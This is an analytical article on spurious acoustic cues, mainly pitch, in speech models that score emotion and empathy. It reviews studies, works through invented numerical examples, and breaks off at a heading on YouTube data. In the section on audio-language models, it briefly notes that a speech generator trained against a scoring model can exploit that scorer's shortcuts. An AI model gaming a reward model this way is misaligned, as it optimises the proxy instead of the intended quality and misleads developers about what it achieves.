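# Spurious acoustic cues in speech models that score emotion and empathy

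## How a voice becomes an emotion or empathy score, and when a cue is spurious

Speech emotion recognition (SER) predicts an emotion label or score from a speech recording. A smaller line of work uses the same methods to score empathy, for example how caring a doctor or a helpline counsellor sounds. In both cases, a model usually learns from recordings that people have labelled, and its developers judge it by how well its output matches the labels on recordings it was not trained on.

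A model can pass that test by relying on something other than emotion. Recordings also carry the speaker's sex, age, accent and identity, as well as the noise of the room. Suppose that most of the angry clips in a collection come from one echoing studio. A model that detects the echo will appear to detect anger until someone uses it in another room. A rule like this, which works on a model's training and test data but fails when an accidental association breaks, is a shortcut.

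People conflate three claims about pitch. The first is that pitch correlates with rated empathy in a set of recordings, which anyone with the recordings and ratings can check. The second is that a model uses pitch, which takes an experiment to establish. The third is that using pitch is an error, which is a judgement that depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Nobody appears to have published proof that a deployed product scores empathy by pitch alone.

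### From recording to score

The older kind of system starts from acoustic features, which are numbers that software computes from the sound wave. The best known is fundamental frequency (F0), the rate in hertz at which the vocal folds vibrate, which listeners hear as pitch. To estimate it, the software cuts the recording into overlapping slices a few hundredths of a second long and finds the interval at which the wave repeats in each slice. A wave that repeats every 5 milliseconds has an F0 of 200 Hz. A sound like "s" has no F0, because the vocal folds don't vibrate. Other common features are intensity, which listeners hear as loudness, speaking rate, and jitter, the small variation in length from one vocal-fold cycle to the next. Pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm together make up prosody. A paralinguistic cue is anything in the voice other than the words that carries information, such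 as a hesitation or a tone.

The software then summarises the slices, say as a clip's average F0 and how much it varies, and a trained predictor turns the summary into a score. In the simplest version the predictor is a weighted sum:

score = w₀ + w₁ × (average F0) + w₂ × (intensity) + w₃ × (speaking rate) + …

Training adjusts the weights to bring the scores as close as possible to the labels that people gave. Shortcuts arise because training gives weight to any feature that brings the scores closer to the labels, whatever the reason it helps.

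Sanjeewa (2025), in *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy Using the Vocals of Mental Health Helpline Counselors*, built models to score empathy from counsellors' voices in 57 calls to an Australian suicide helpline. Two annotators who had worked as helpline counsellors rated short segments of the counsellors' speech for empathy from 1 to 5. Sanjeewa discarded the segments rated 3, computed 55 vocal features for every 30-millisecond slice of the remaining 643 segments, kept the features that best separated high ratings from low ones, and fitted three kinds of statistical model. The best model reached an AUC of 0.617. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-empathy item above a randomly chosen low-empathy one, so 0.5 is chance.) Neither pitch nor F0 appears by name among the 23 features that remained after the first round of selection.

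All of those counsellors were women, so the models could not rely on differences between men's and women's voices. This rules out gender as a confound, which is a variable associated with both the input feature and the label. Recording site can be another. However, the models were not tested on men's voices.

Many newer systems replace hand-picked features with an embedding, the internal numbers that a large network produces when it processes the recording. The network has already been trained on a large amount of unlabelled speech. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) uses three such networks, XLS-R, HuBERT and WavLM. Each turns a clip into a sequence of vectors of 1,024 numbers. In the paper's simplest set-up, a small additional network averages the vectors over time, reduces the average to 128 numbers and maps those to seven emotions.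 Nobody chose the 1,024 numbers, and none of them has a name. Removing F0 from an embedding is therefore much harder than deleting it from a list of features, and looking at the embedding won't show whether it contains pitch.

The output may be a category such as anger, or a position on two scales, arousal (how calm or excited the emotion is, also called activation) and valence (how pleasant it is). Researchers disagree about which is better. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), a dissertation, uses categories, arguing that people perceive them better across cultures.

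An audio-language model is a large language model that takes sound as direct input, not only a transcript. A user can play it a clip and ask in words how the speaker sounds, without needing a separate predictor. Developers can also use the scores to train another model, such as a speech generator, rather than show them to a person. The scoring model is then called a reward model, and the generator can learn to exploit any shortcut the scores rely on.

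### Whose judgement the label records

Giordano and colleagues worked with Emozionalmente, an Italian collection of 6,902 acted clips by 431 speakers. Each clip is labeled with the emotion the speaker had to act and with the judgments of five listeners. A single listener's judgment matched the acted emotion 66.4% of the time. The most common of the five judgments matched it 79.1% of the time, ranging from 92% for neutral speech to 67% for fear.

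Models trained on the two kinds of label therefore learn different tasks. Giordano and colleagues' best model for the acted emotion had an average recall of 0.825 across the seven emotions, and their best model for the emotion listeners chose most often had 0.746. Recall is the share of each emotion's clips that the model labels correctly. They warn against taking the lower score to mean a worse model. Models trained on the listeners' most common choice got 92% of test clips right when all five listeners agreed; they got 48% right when the vote was tied and an arbitrary rule picked the "correct" answer.

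Neither an emotion label nor an empathy label records what the speaker felt. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained WavLM on podcast clips labelled by observers, then tested it on recordings whose speakers had also rated themselves. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On MuSE, a collection of unscripted English monologues, the coefficient for the model's arousal scores was 0.48 against observers' ratings and 0.029 against the speakers' own. For valence it fell less, from 0.42 to 0.258.

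The model's errors don't explain all of that. The human observers' arousal ratings on MuSE didn't agree with the speakers' either (−0.039), so a model that reproduced the observers' ratings perfectly would also have failed to match the speakers'. In IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, the arousal score fell only from 0.61 to 0.534. There the speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which El-Tawil and colleagues think is the likely reason their ratings are closer to an observer's.

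An empathy label could mean more things than an emotion label. Perceived empathy is how empathetic a listener judges a speaker to be, which may differ from what the speaker feels and from how accurately the speaker understands the other person. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, Hoffstädt, Stouthard and colleagues (2020) asked patients and oncologists in 41 Dutch consultations to rate how much empathy the oncologist had shown, from 0 to 100. Patients gave 85 on average and the oncologists gave themselves 62, and the ratings barely correlated (r = 0.12). Patients' anxiety and satisfaction afterwards were associated with their own ratings but not with the oncologists' ratings, which is a decent argument for caring about perceived empathy in its own right.

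Whether women score as more empathetic than men can also depend on the choice of label. *Impact of physician empathy on patient outcomes* (Surchat, Carrard and colleagues, 2022) compared six measures of empathy on the same 61 Swiss family doctors. The women rated their own empathic concern higher than the men did (4.27 against 3.93 out of 5). On a test of recognising emotions in photographs of faces, women and men scored the same, about 18 out of 24. Trained observers who scored the consultations on a seven-point scale gave the women 3.43 and the men 3.25, but the difference was not statistically significant. A higher-pitched voice would therefore predict a higher score if the training labels came from these doctors' self-ratings, but not if they came from the face test.

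### What listeners get from a voice

People recognise emotion from tone of voice with moderate success. In *Speak or shout?*, Chinese and Arab listeners scored 0.59 for emotions in the prosody of their native language and 0.69 for non-speech vocalisations, on an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. In *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis* (Zhang and Pell, 2022), Canadian and Chinese listeners heard speech in English, Mandarin and Hindi, and each group did better in its own language. Both groups also judged the speaker's feelings to be at least as intense as the vocal display. Listeners thus readily infer what a person feels from how they sound, an inference that failed for arousal on MuSE.

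The safer reading of the evidence is that people identify others' emotions about as well from the voice alone as from voice and picture together. Kraus (2017), in *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy*, argued from five experiments that they do better with the voice alone. Empathic accuracy here means correctly identifying another person's emotions, which is different from sounding empathetic. A published comment, *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions* (2018), reanalysed the same data and found the advantage too slight to matter in practice. Kraus's own supplementary checks, which calculated accuracy differently, found no significant advantage in three of the five experiments.

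A voice does not always help a speaker come across as empathetic. *The empathic voice penalty*, a preprint covering 799 participants, reports that people rated the quality of empathetic messages lower as speech than as text. The drop was larger for messages from AI systems than for those from humans.

Psychologists often use the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik, to describe how a listener judges a speaker's state from the voice. The state affects several acoustic cues at once, and the listener combines them into a judgement. According to *How Psychological Stress Affects Emotional Prosody*, the cues are probabilistic and partly redundant, so no single cue is foolproof, and a listener can often judge from only some of them. In *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication*, Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer (2015) fitted a version of the model to actors' recordings from two cultures and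 confirmed that arousal plays the central role. Because cues are probabilistic, one can be weak or often wrong without being spurious.

### When a cue is spurious

A cue is spurious for a given target when it predicts the label only through an accidental association, so it stops being predictive once that association is broken. One way to break the association is to rebalance the data so that the confound no longer correlates with the label. Another is to run a counterfactual test, which changes one property of a recording, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the score changes as it should.

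In this invented example, listeners have rated 1,000 clips for empathy, half high and half low. For simplicity, every clip has exactly the F0 of its group.

| | Women | Men | Average F0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 clips with high ratings | 400 clips at 195 Hz | 100 clips at 115 Hz | 179 Hz |
| 500 clips with low ratings | 100 clips at 205 Hz | 400 clips at 125 Hz | 141 Hz |

The rule "above 160 Hz means empathetic" puts every woman in the high group and every man in the low group. It classifies 400 women and 400 men correctly, so it is 80% accurate. The rule also seems to fit the average pitches, which are 38 Hz higher for the high-rated clips than for the low-rated ones.

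Within each gender, though, the high-rated clips are *lower*, by 10 Hz: 195 against 205 for women, 115 against 125 for men. The overall average points the other way only because most of the high-rated clips happen to be by women. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.)

If the genders are balanced, with 250 women and 250 men at each rating, and the four pitches stay the same, the rule still separates women from men. But gender no longer predicts the rating, so accuracy falls to 50%. The order of the average pitches also reverses, to 155 Hz for high ratings and 165 Hz for low. If the original imbalance were reversed, with 400 men and 100 women among the high-rated clips and 100 men and 400 women among the low-rated ones, the rule would be right 20% of the time.

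A speaker-independent test, in which no test speaker appears in the training data, would not catch the problem. It guards against a model that recognises particular people, but a thousand new speakers recruited in the same way would include the same lopsided mix of men and women, so the rule would score 80% again.

The example also shows that the three claims about pitch are separate. Pitch correlates with rated empathy in the original 1,000 clips (r is about 0.5), and the 160 Hz rule uses pitch. Using pitch that way is an error, because the rule only works while most of the high-rated speakers are women. But the rule "below 200 Hz for a woman, below 120 Hz for a man" also uses pitch, and it gets every clip right both before and after the balancing. So finding that a model uses pitch doesn't show whether it is using pitch wrongly.

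### The argument over pitch

Real pitch data have the same problem. Men on average have a lower F0 and lower vocal tract resonances than women. But F0 also changes with emotion, so a reading of 180 Hz might come from a calm woman or an agitated man. *Impaired socio-emotional processing in a developmental music disorder* reports measurements for one set of emotional speech recordings, in which average F0 was 221.5 Hz for pleasure, 304.5 Hz for anger and 328 Hz for fear.

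McHenry, Parker and colleagues (2011), in *Voice analysis during bad news discussion in oncology*, measured the voices of six male and six female cancer clinicians talking to patients, once while giving bad news and once while saying neutral things such as when a test would take place. Eight of the twelve lowered their pitch for the bad news. Averages calculated from the published table fell from 132 Hz to 124 Hz for the men and from 198 Hz to 186 Hz for the women. Pitch therefore differed by about 10 Hz between the two ways of speaking and by more than 60 Hz between the genders. For a model that takes in raw F0, the difference due to gender is about six times as large as the difference due to how the clinician is speaking.

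The same study also offers some support for the view that pitch is a legitimate part of how empathy sounds, in which case a scoring model that ignored pitch would miss part of what it is meant to measure. McHenry and colleagues filtered the recordings until the words were unintelligible but the melody and speed remained, and played them to 27 graduate students. (The paper gives the filter's cut-off as 30 Hz, presumably a misprint, since that would have removed the pitch as well.) The students rated the bad-news speech as more caring, 3.66 against 3.42 on a seven-point scale. A systematic review, *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, concludes that in telehealth advice a lower pitch, slower rate and softer volume often convey empathy, especially in female voices. *What can clinicians do to improve outcomes across psychiatric treatments*, a review of psychiatric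 care, lists pitch, intonation and speech rate among the non-verbal means of showing empathy. *AEQ-Bench* (2026), a test of empathy for models that handle sound as well as text, is based on the premise that delivery matters as much as wording.

The oncology result is weaker than it looks. According to the paper's abstract, listeners also found the bad-news speech more sympathetic, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). The significance test treats all 324 pairings of a listener with a clinician as independent, which overstates the precision. The main problem is that speaking rate fell along with pitch, so we can't tell which of them the students were responding to. One woman whose pitch and rate hardly changed still came across as more caring in the bad-news clips, and another got the most distinctive ratings with no change in pitch, apparently because she nearly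 halved her speed.

The best support for the rival view, that pitch mostly stands in for who is speaking, comes from experiments that alter a voice and keep everything else the same. In *The Influence of Voice Masculinity and Femininity on Adults' Expectations*, Garnham, Canessa-Pollard and colleagues (2026) took recordings of eight children saying one sentence and changed the spacing of their formants, the resonances that make a voice sound as if it comes from a larger or smaller body, without changing F0. Parents and teachers then guessed how good each child would be at various school subjects. In science, computing and mathematics, boys were rated 3.75 out of 5 with the more feminine version of their voice and 4.24 with the more masculine version. The more masculine version lowered their ratings in art, literacy and music. Listeners' ratings followed the stereotype even though they already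 knew whether they were hearing boys or girls, but the effect was less clear for the girls' voices.

That study concerns competence in children and changed formants, not pitch, so it can't show that adults' pitch biases ratings of empathy. It does show that human raters can put a gender stereotype into the labels. If raters of empathy do something similar, whether a model that tracks the stereotype is wrong depends on what it is meant to measure. It would be right about perceived empathy, since the listeners did hear the voice that way, but wrong about what the speaker felt or understood. Balancing men and women across the ratings would hide the bias in the averages, but the raters would still be biased.

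Much of the disagreement about pitch depends on what it is being compared with. The evidence for pitch as a cue links empathy to a voice that is lower than the speaker's usual level, or lower than similar voices. This evidence is modest but fairly consistent in direction. It does not support the idea that higher voices are more empathetic, which is the rule a model would learn from data where most of the high-rated speakers are women. Neither side can cite a direct experiment from these studies that shifts the pitch of an adult's recording, holds everything else fixed, and asks listeners whether the speaker sounds more or less empathetic.

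## Matched pitch as a measure of therapist empathy

Much of the research on pitch and empathy comes from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, often for drink or drug problems, in which the counsellor avoids judging and tries to draw out the client's own reasons to change. Trained observers usually rate the counsellor's empathy from recordings. *Rate My Therapist* (Xiao, Imel and colleagues, 2015) reports that rating a 20-minute segment takes 85 minutes of work, including training. If software could measure empathy from the voice instead, a busy clinic could check thousands of sessions a year.

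In an early study, therapists who raised their pitch and spoke louder got lower empathy ratings. Xiao, Bone and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling therapist empathy through prosody in drug addiction counseling*, took 71 sessions with high empathy scores and 46 with low ones from a pool of 836. They averaged pitch, energy (roughly, loudness) and three other features over each utterance, sorted every value into low, medium or high, and measured how often each combination occurred in a session. Medium-length therapist utterances with high pitch and high energy stood out. Sessions with more of these tended to have lower empathy ratings (r = −0.47).

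Xiao and colleagues normalised the features separately for each speaker in each session, so "high" pitch means high relative to the speaker's own pitch in that session. A woman's pitch didn't count as high just because women's voices tend to be higher. The result therefore concerns moments when a therapist's pitch goes above his or her usual level. It fits the oncology recordings, in which clinicians mostly lowered their pitch for bad news and sounded more caring.

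The correlation of −0.47 probably overstates the link, because choosing sessions from the two ends of the rating scale inflates a correlation. It also depends on how much the therapist talks, because these utterances are counted as a share of all speakers' utterances. When they are counted as a share of the therapist's own utterances, the correlation is −0.33. The pattern is also fairly rare, occurring in about 6% of therapists' utterances.

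### Measuring whether two voices move together

Other studies looked at both speakers. People in conversation tend to become more alike in how they speak, which researchers call entrainment or synchrony. F0 tends to rise with arousal, so a therapist whose pitch rises and falls with the client's may be sharing the client's level of arousal. Vocal synchrony measures this matching as the correlation between the therapist's and the client's mean F0 over a session.

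To compute it, software or a person first marks who is speaking when. The software then measures F0 at short intervals (every quarter of a second in the study of Swiss family doctors by Surchat and colleagues) and averages it for each speaker over each minute. Write Tₘ and Cₘ for the therapist's and client's averages in minute m, and T̄ and C̄ for their averages over the whole session. The correlation is then

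r = Σ(Tₘ − T̄)(Cₘ − C̄) / √[Σ(Tₘ − T̄)² × Σ(Cₘ − C̄)²]

Here is an invented five-minute session between a female therapist and a male client.

| Mean F0 (Hz) | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 | Session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therapist | 194 | 198 | 200 | 202 | 206 | 200 |
| Client | 116 | 120 | 118 | 122 | 124 | 120 |

The top of the fraction is 52 and the bottom is √(80 × 40), so r is 0.92. The 80 Hz gap between the two voices doesn't affect r, because the formula subtracts each speaker's own average. Published studies apply the same idea using statistical models that handle many sessions at once.

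A second version of the measure averages each speaker's pitch over a session, then correlates the therapists' averages with the clients' across sessions. The correlation is positive when therapists' voices tend to be higher in sessions where clients' voices are higher. In this version, the difference in pitch between men's and women's voices does not cancel out.

Imel, Barco and colleagues (2013), in *The Association of Therapist Empathy and Synchrony in Vocally Encoded Arousal*, applied the idea to 89 motivational interviewing sessions with standardised patients (people trained to play a client). Independent observers had rated each session high or low in empathy. The therapist's and patient's mean F0 correlated at 0.71 overall. The correlation fell to −0.08 when the researchers paired therapists with patients at random, so it depended on who was talking to whom. The correlation for the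 real pairs was higher in the high-empathy sessions (0.80) than in the low-empathy ones (0.36). Imel and colleagues presented this as initial evidence for an objective and unobtrusive way to assess therapists.

In *Modeling Therapist Empathy and Vocal Entrainment in Drug Addiction Counseling*, Xiao, Georgiou and colleagues (2013) found that a larger pitch difference between therapist and patient correlated with lower empathy ratings (r = −0.31) in 114 sessions. The patient's share of the talking time, which can be measured with a stopwatch, correlated with empathy almost as strongly (r = 0.27).

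### Attempts to repeat the result

Gaume, Hallgren and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling empathy as synchrony in clinician and patient vocally encoded emotional arousal*, tried and failed to replicate Imel's finding in two larger samples, one of 208 motivational interviews with young adults about alcohol and one of 204 general practice consultations. Coders rated every session for empathy on two established scales. Synchrony was no higher in the high-empathy sessions in either sample, on either scale, whether the researchers measured it minute by minute or session by session.

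Gaume and colleagues suggest that differences in culture, language, patients or setting might explain the failure. That is possible, but the alcohol sessions used the same style of counselling as the original study, so setting is a weak explanation for that half of the result. A small sample is also a weak explanation. If the true correlations were 0.80 and 0.36, the correlations in two groups of 100 independent sessions would differ by about five standard errors, which would be hard to miss.

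A team in Hong Kong looked for matching with a different measure. Tao, Chui and colleagues (2022), in *CUEMPATHY*, describe 156 counselling sessions in Cantonese, four from each of 39 pairs of a trainee therapist and a client. Observers rated the therapist's empathy from video, and the clients gave their own ratings after each session. The measure compares each of the therapist's turns with the client's turn just before it:

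D = average of |t − c| over all such pairs of turns

Here t is the therapist's pitch (or intensity) in a turn minus her average for the session, and c is the client's pitch (or intensity) minus his average. A small D means the therapist answers about as far from her usual level as the client was from his. Xiao, Imel and colleagues (2015) had earlier used a similar averaged difference for speaking rate in *Analyzing speech rate entrainment and its relation to therapist empathy*.

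For intensity, D correlated with the observers' empathy ratings at −0.17 (p < 0.05), so therapists whose loudness was closer to the client's got slightly higher ratings. For pitch the correlation was also negative but not statistically significant. (Cantonese uses pitch to tell words apart, which adds variation that has nothing to do with emotion and may have made an effect harder to see.)

Even the intensity result is fragile. A correlation of −0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings. The analysis also counts four sessions by the same two people as four independent observations. If each set of four sessions carried no more information than one session, there would be only 39 observations, and a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about 0.3.

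D is also a flawed measure of matching because two people who barely vary will have a small D even if neither is responding to the other. Suppose a client alternates between 1 decibel above and 1 below his usual loudness, and the therapist always does the opposite. Their correlation is −1 and their D is 2. Suppose another client alternates between 8 above and 8 below, and the therapist follows him with 4 above and 4 below. Their correlation is +1, but their D is 4, which makes them a worse match than the first pair by this measure.

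Something like this may have happened in the Hong Kong recordings. *Characterizing Therapist's Speaking Style in Relation to Empathy in Psychotherapy* (Tao, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that therapists who spoke with a steady tone and volume got higher ratings, with correlations of about 0.2. The study measured steadiness within utterances, not between turns, so this doesn't prove that D reflected steadiness. But *A Study on Prosodic Entrainment in Relation to Therapist Empathy* (Tao, Lee and colleagues, 2023) directly measured how often the two speakers' loudness rose and fell together, and found that more synchrony in average loudness went with *lower* observer ratings (r = −0.20).

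In the 2023 study, synchrony in median pitch was associated with higher empathy ratings from observers (r = 0.23) but lower ones from clients (r = −0.24). Both correlations are easy to overinterpret, because Tao and colleagues tried sections of 20, 30, 40 and 50 turns and reported whichever gave the most significant result, in a table of 42 correlations. The correlation with observers' ratings was not significant when they used mean pitch instead of the median, although the two measures are almost the same. The disagreement between observers and clients is less surprising, since their empathy ratings barely correlated (r = −0.07).

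### What might explain the original result

Imel's result is probably not due to chance alone. If the 89 sessions were independent and split evenly between high and low empathy, the gap between 0.80 and 0.36 would be about 3.3 standard errors. But if a few therapists or standardised patients took part in many of the sessions, the effective sample was smaller than 89.

The speakers' genders could also create a correlation, at least in the version of the measure that compares sessions. If half the sessions pair two women with voices around 200 Hz and half pair two men with voices around 120 Hz, the correlation across sessions will be close to 1 even if no speaker adjusts to the other. If the high-empathy group contained more same-gender pairs, it would show more "synchrony" unless the analysis adjusted for gender. A comparison with randomly paired speakers doesn't rule this out, because random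 pairing breaks up the same-gender pairs as well as the conversations.

The Swiss study's design protects against this. Each doctor saw two men and two women, and Surchat and colleagues controlled for both speakers' gender when they computed synchrony. They had pitch data for about 204 consultations, the same number as in Gaume's general practice sample, and three researchers worked on both papers, so the recordings are probably the same. If so, synchrony did not track rated empathy in a sample where the mix of genders could not have produced the effect.

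A shared recording channel can also make pitch appear matched. When one microphone picks up both people, a change in background noise can disturb the measurements of both voices at once. Software can also attribute some of the client's speech to the therapist, so that the client's pitch changes appear in both averages. In *Rate My Therapist*, automatic separation of the speakers was wrong for 18% of the time. Random pairing doesn't control for these problems either, because it also separates voices that shared a microphone. A stricter check would keep each real pair together and shuffle the order of one speaker's minutes, which preserves the genders and the microphone but removes any matching over time.

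Tao and colleagues gave each speaker a separate lapel microphone, although they mixed the two channels into one before aligning the speech with the transcript. Their non-significant result for pitch would be expected if a shared channel had caused Imel's earlier finding. However, their measure, language and clients also differed from Imel's. To explain Imel's finding, a shared channel would also have to distort the high-empathy sessions more than the low-empathy ones, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

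The best-supported explanation is that pitch synchrony is real but is a sign of something other than empathy. Of the six measures that Surchat and colleagues compared, only synchrony predicted how patients afterwards rated their satisfaction, the quality of the consultation and their trust in the doctor. An increase of 0.25 in synchrony (about one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of a top mark by roughly 1.5 for satisfaction, 1.8 for quality and 1.4 for trust (figures converted from the published odds ratios). These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for quality of about 1.3 to 2.6. Observers' ratings of the doctor's empathy predicted none of the three outcomes. Surchat and colleagues conclude that synchrony covers more than empathy and could serve as a proxy for the quality of the relationship.

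They also found that synchrony was higher for male doctors, averaging 0.41, against 0.29 for female doctors. Four of the other five measures showed no significant gender difference, including the two in which observers coded the doctor's behaviour. Surchat and colleagues suggest that patients may have been adjusting their pitch to the male doctors, perhaps because people tend to give men in that role more status. A correlation can't show who is following whom. If their explanation is right, a clinic that scored empathy by synchrony would give male doctors higher scores because their patients deferred to them.

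Synchrony between therapist and client is not reliably associated with a good relationship. *Vocal Synchrony in Psychotherapy* (2014) reports that therapists and clients matched each other's pitch, but that more matching was associated with poorer relationships and greater distress. *The Self and Its Intersubjective Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, a systematic review, describes a similar result in people with social anxiety disorder, whose symptoms were more severe when pitch synchrony was greater. By contrast, *Associations of patient-rated emotional bond and vocally encoded emotional arousal* (Bryan, Baucom and colleagues, 2018) reports more synchrony in crisis interventions with acutely suicidal military personnel when the patient felt a stronger emotional bond with the clinician.

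These studies differ in too many ways to show why the direction changes. But a measure that rises with trust during doctor's appointments and with distress during therapy isn't usable as an empathy score. The studies don't rule out that some therapists show empathy partly by matching a client's pitch.

### Scoring the words instead

*Rate My Therapist* took a different approach and ignored the voice once software had turned it into text. Xiao and colleagues used 200 motivational interviewing sessions, 121 with high empathy ratings and 79 with low ones. They built one statistical model of the words in high-empathy sessions and another of the words in low-empathy sessions. For each thing the counsellor said, the two models gave a likelihood, and the system combined them:

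score = L(high) / [L(high) + L(low)]

An utterance three times as likely under the high-empathy model as under the low-empathy model scores 0.75. The system averaged the scores over the session, separately for single words, word pairs and three-word sequences, and combined the results into one prediction. Xiao and colleagues tested it on each counsellor in turn after training on all the others, so the test was speaker-independent.

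The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.65. The system correctly classified 82% of sessions as high or low empathy, compared with 60.5% for guessing "high" every time. On a smaller set of sessions, individual human raters agreed with the average rating's classification about 90% of the time. The speech recogniser had a word error rate of 44.6%, but using human transcripts raised the system's accuracy only to 85%. In about a quarter of sessions, the software couldn't identify which speaker was the counsellor, so it treated both speakers' words as the counsellor's.

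The same group's system based on prosody had reached 75%, where guessing would have scored 61%. The prosody and word-based systems were scored on different selections of sessions, so the gap between them shows only roughly how much more information the words contain. In *More than reflections*, Lord, Sheng and colleagues (2014) also found matching in the words, with therapists' and clients' language styles more alike in high-empathy sessions.

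Researchers still often score empathy from transcripts. *Empirical Modeling of Therapist–Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) used large language models to score psychotherapy transcripts for four components of empathy, along with rapport, self-disclosure and the client's emotions. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with trained raters' scores. This average is close to the 2015 figure, but it includes many qualities besides empathy, so the similarity doesn't show that progress has stopped.

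A system that uses only words can't raise a therapist's score for having a low voice or matching the client's pitch. The voice can still affect the score indirectly, through speech recognition errors, though Xiao and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates by the therapist's gender, age or ethnicity. Noise had a clearer effect, with more errors in noisier recordings of real patients.

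But models can learn shortcuts from words too. The phrases most typical of high empathy included "it sounds like" and "what I'm hearing", which counsellors use when they reflect a client's words back. The phrases most typical of low empathy included "using card a", "past twelve months" and "please answer the", which look like parts of a standard questionnaire. Raters may well have been right that a counsellor reading out a questionnaire was showing little empathy. But in a clinic where every counsellor has to ask those questions, a model that relied on such phrases would lower every counsellor's score, however warm they were.

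## Classifiers that score empathy in short recordings

Comparing the pitch of two speakers takes a whole session, but a product that gave live feedback would have to score empathy from a few seconds of one person's voice. Other researchers have tried to do this with English recordings, including Sanjeewa's set of suicide helpline calls and speech that a group at Columbia University collected from YouTube videos. Some models beat chance on both collections, but it's unclear how much of their success comes from recognising empathy.

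### The helpline result is less precise than it looks

Sanjeewa's best model had an AUC of 0.617. An AUC comes from pairing every high-empathy item with every low-empathy item:

AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a model gives three high-empathy clips scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two low-empathy clips scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The high-empathy clip has the higher score in four of the six possible pairings of a high-empathy clip with a low-empathy one, so the AUC is 0.67.

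Sanjeewa gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.613 to 0.622, which is remarkably narrow for 57 calls. The reason is that the analysis treats each 30-millisecond slice of sound as a separate observation. After cleaning there were 95,034 slices, and a standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC gives about ±0.004 for that many independent observations, close to the published figure. (One of the tests comparing the models also has 186,283 degrees of freedom, which would be impossible with 643 segments.)

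The slices are far from independent, because neighbouring slices overlap by half, all the slices in a segment share one rating, and all the segments in a call share one counsellor and one telephone line. If each segment counts as one observation, the same formula gives an interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.67. If the segments within a call are so alike that each call counts only once, the interval is about 0.45 to 0.78, which includes chance. The correct interval lies between these two, depending on how much the segments within a call differ.

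Sanjeewa also concludes that the best model, a logistic regression, outperforms the other two, which had AUCs of 0.605 and 0.600. All three models scored the same recordings, so a comparison between them can be more precise than the interval for any one model. But a gap of 0.012 in 57 calls is still poor evidence that one method is better.

Using slices may also understate how informative the voice is. The AUC of 0.617 appears to describe single 30-millisecond slices, which are too short for anyone to judge empathy from. A segment had about 150 usable slices on average, so averaging their scores might separate high-empathy segments from low-empathy ones more accurately.

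### How 75% accuracy fits with an AUC of 0.605

The model with an AUC of 0.605 classified 75% of items correctly, which sounds much better. But 497 of the 643 segments had the same label, so a program that gave that label to everything would be right 77% of the time. If the slices divide in about the same proportions as the segments, none of the three models beat it. Their accuracies were 75%, 74% and 69%. (Sanjeewa describes the 497 as low-empathy segments in the methods and as high-empathy segments in the results. The share is 77% either way.)

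Accuracy can be high even when a model is poor at telling two classes apart, because it depends on how common each class is and on the score at which the model switches labels. For example, if 77% of recordings belong to the common class, a model that correctly labels 90% of them and 24% of the rest has an accuracy of 0.77 × 90% + 0.23 × 24%, or 75%. AUC doesn't depend on the mix of classes or the switching point, which is how the logistic regression could have the highest AUC and the lowest accuracy of the three.

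### What the helpline models could have used

Pitch may still be relevant to empathy, even though it isn't among the features that Sanjeewa selected. Before any selection, Sanjeewa dropped 27 features because each was missing more than half of its values. Pitch may have been one of them, since unvoiced sounds have no pitch. A second round of selection then left 16 features, and the model with 75% accuracy used 14 of them.

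Dominant frequency, a measure close to pitch, did survive. Sanjeewa used the soundgen software, and the help page for its *analyze* function defines dominant frequency as the lowest dominant frequency band in the sound. Soundgen can use it as one way of estimating pitch. The direction of its association with empathy is unclear, since Sanjeewa links higher empathy to higher dominant frequency in the results but to lower dominant frequency in the discussion.

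The largest contributor to the 14-feature model, at 39%, was "epoch". According to the help page for soundgen's *getFeatureFlux* (2025), the software measures how much the sound changes from one slice to the next and starts a new, numbered epoch whenever the change exceeds a threshold. If the models used those numbers, a high value would mean the slice came late in a segment or the segment had many abrupt changes. The model could then have learned something about segment length or a slice's position within a segment. Pitch could also influence the model indirectly, because the source file *data-raw/internal.R* lists it among the 14 measurements used to calculate the change. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility.

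Amplitude contributed another 22%, and quieter speech scored as more empathetic. A counsellor may well lower her voice to comfort someone, but amplitude also depends on the headset, its distance from her mouth and the telephone line.

Sanjeewa tested the models on each call after training them on all the others. This prevents a model from recognising a particular call, but the test may not be speaker-independent. The helpline supplied nothing that identified the counsellors, so the same counsellor's calls could have been in both the training and the test data.

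The all-female sample rules out gender as a confound, but differences in age, accent and habitual loudness between the women could still be confounds. The caller's situation could be one too. On two of the three scales for whole calls, counsellors got higher empathy ratings when the caller was at high risk of suicide (correlations of about 0.31). If counsellors also speak more quietly to these callers, a model could appear to detect empathy when it is detecting risk.

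How the models would score men's voices is hard to predict. Higher empathy went with a higher first formant, which would tend to count against men because their vocal tract resonances are lower. But it also went with a lower spectral centroid (more of the energy at low frequencies), which would tend to favour deeper voices. Sanjeewa had only 13 recordings of male counsellors. A supplementary analysis that included counsellors who weren't women performed worse, but it also added a rater from another culture with no training in psychology, so it can't separate the effect of the voices from that of the rater.

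### Empathetic speech on YouTube

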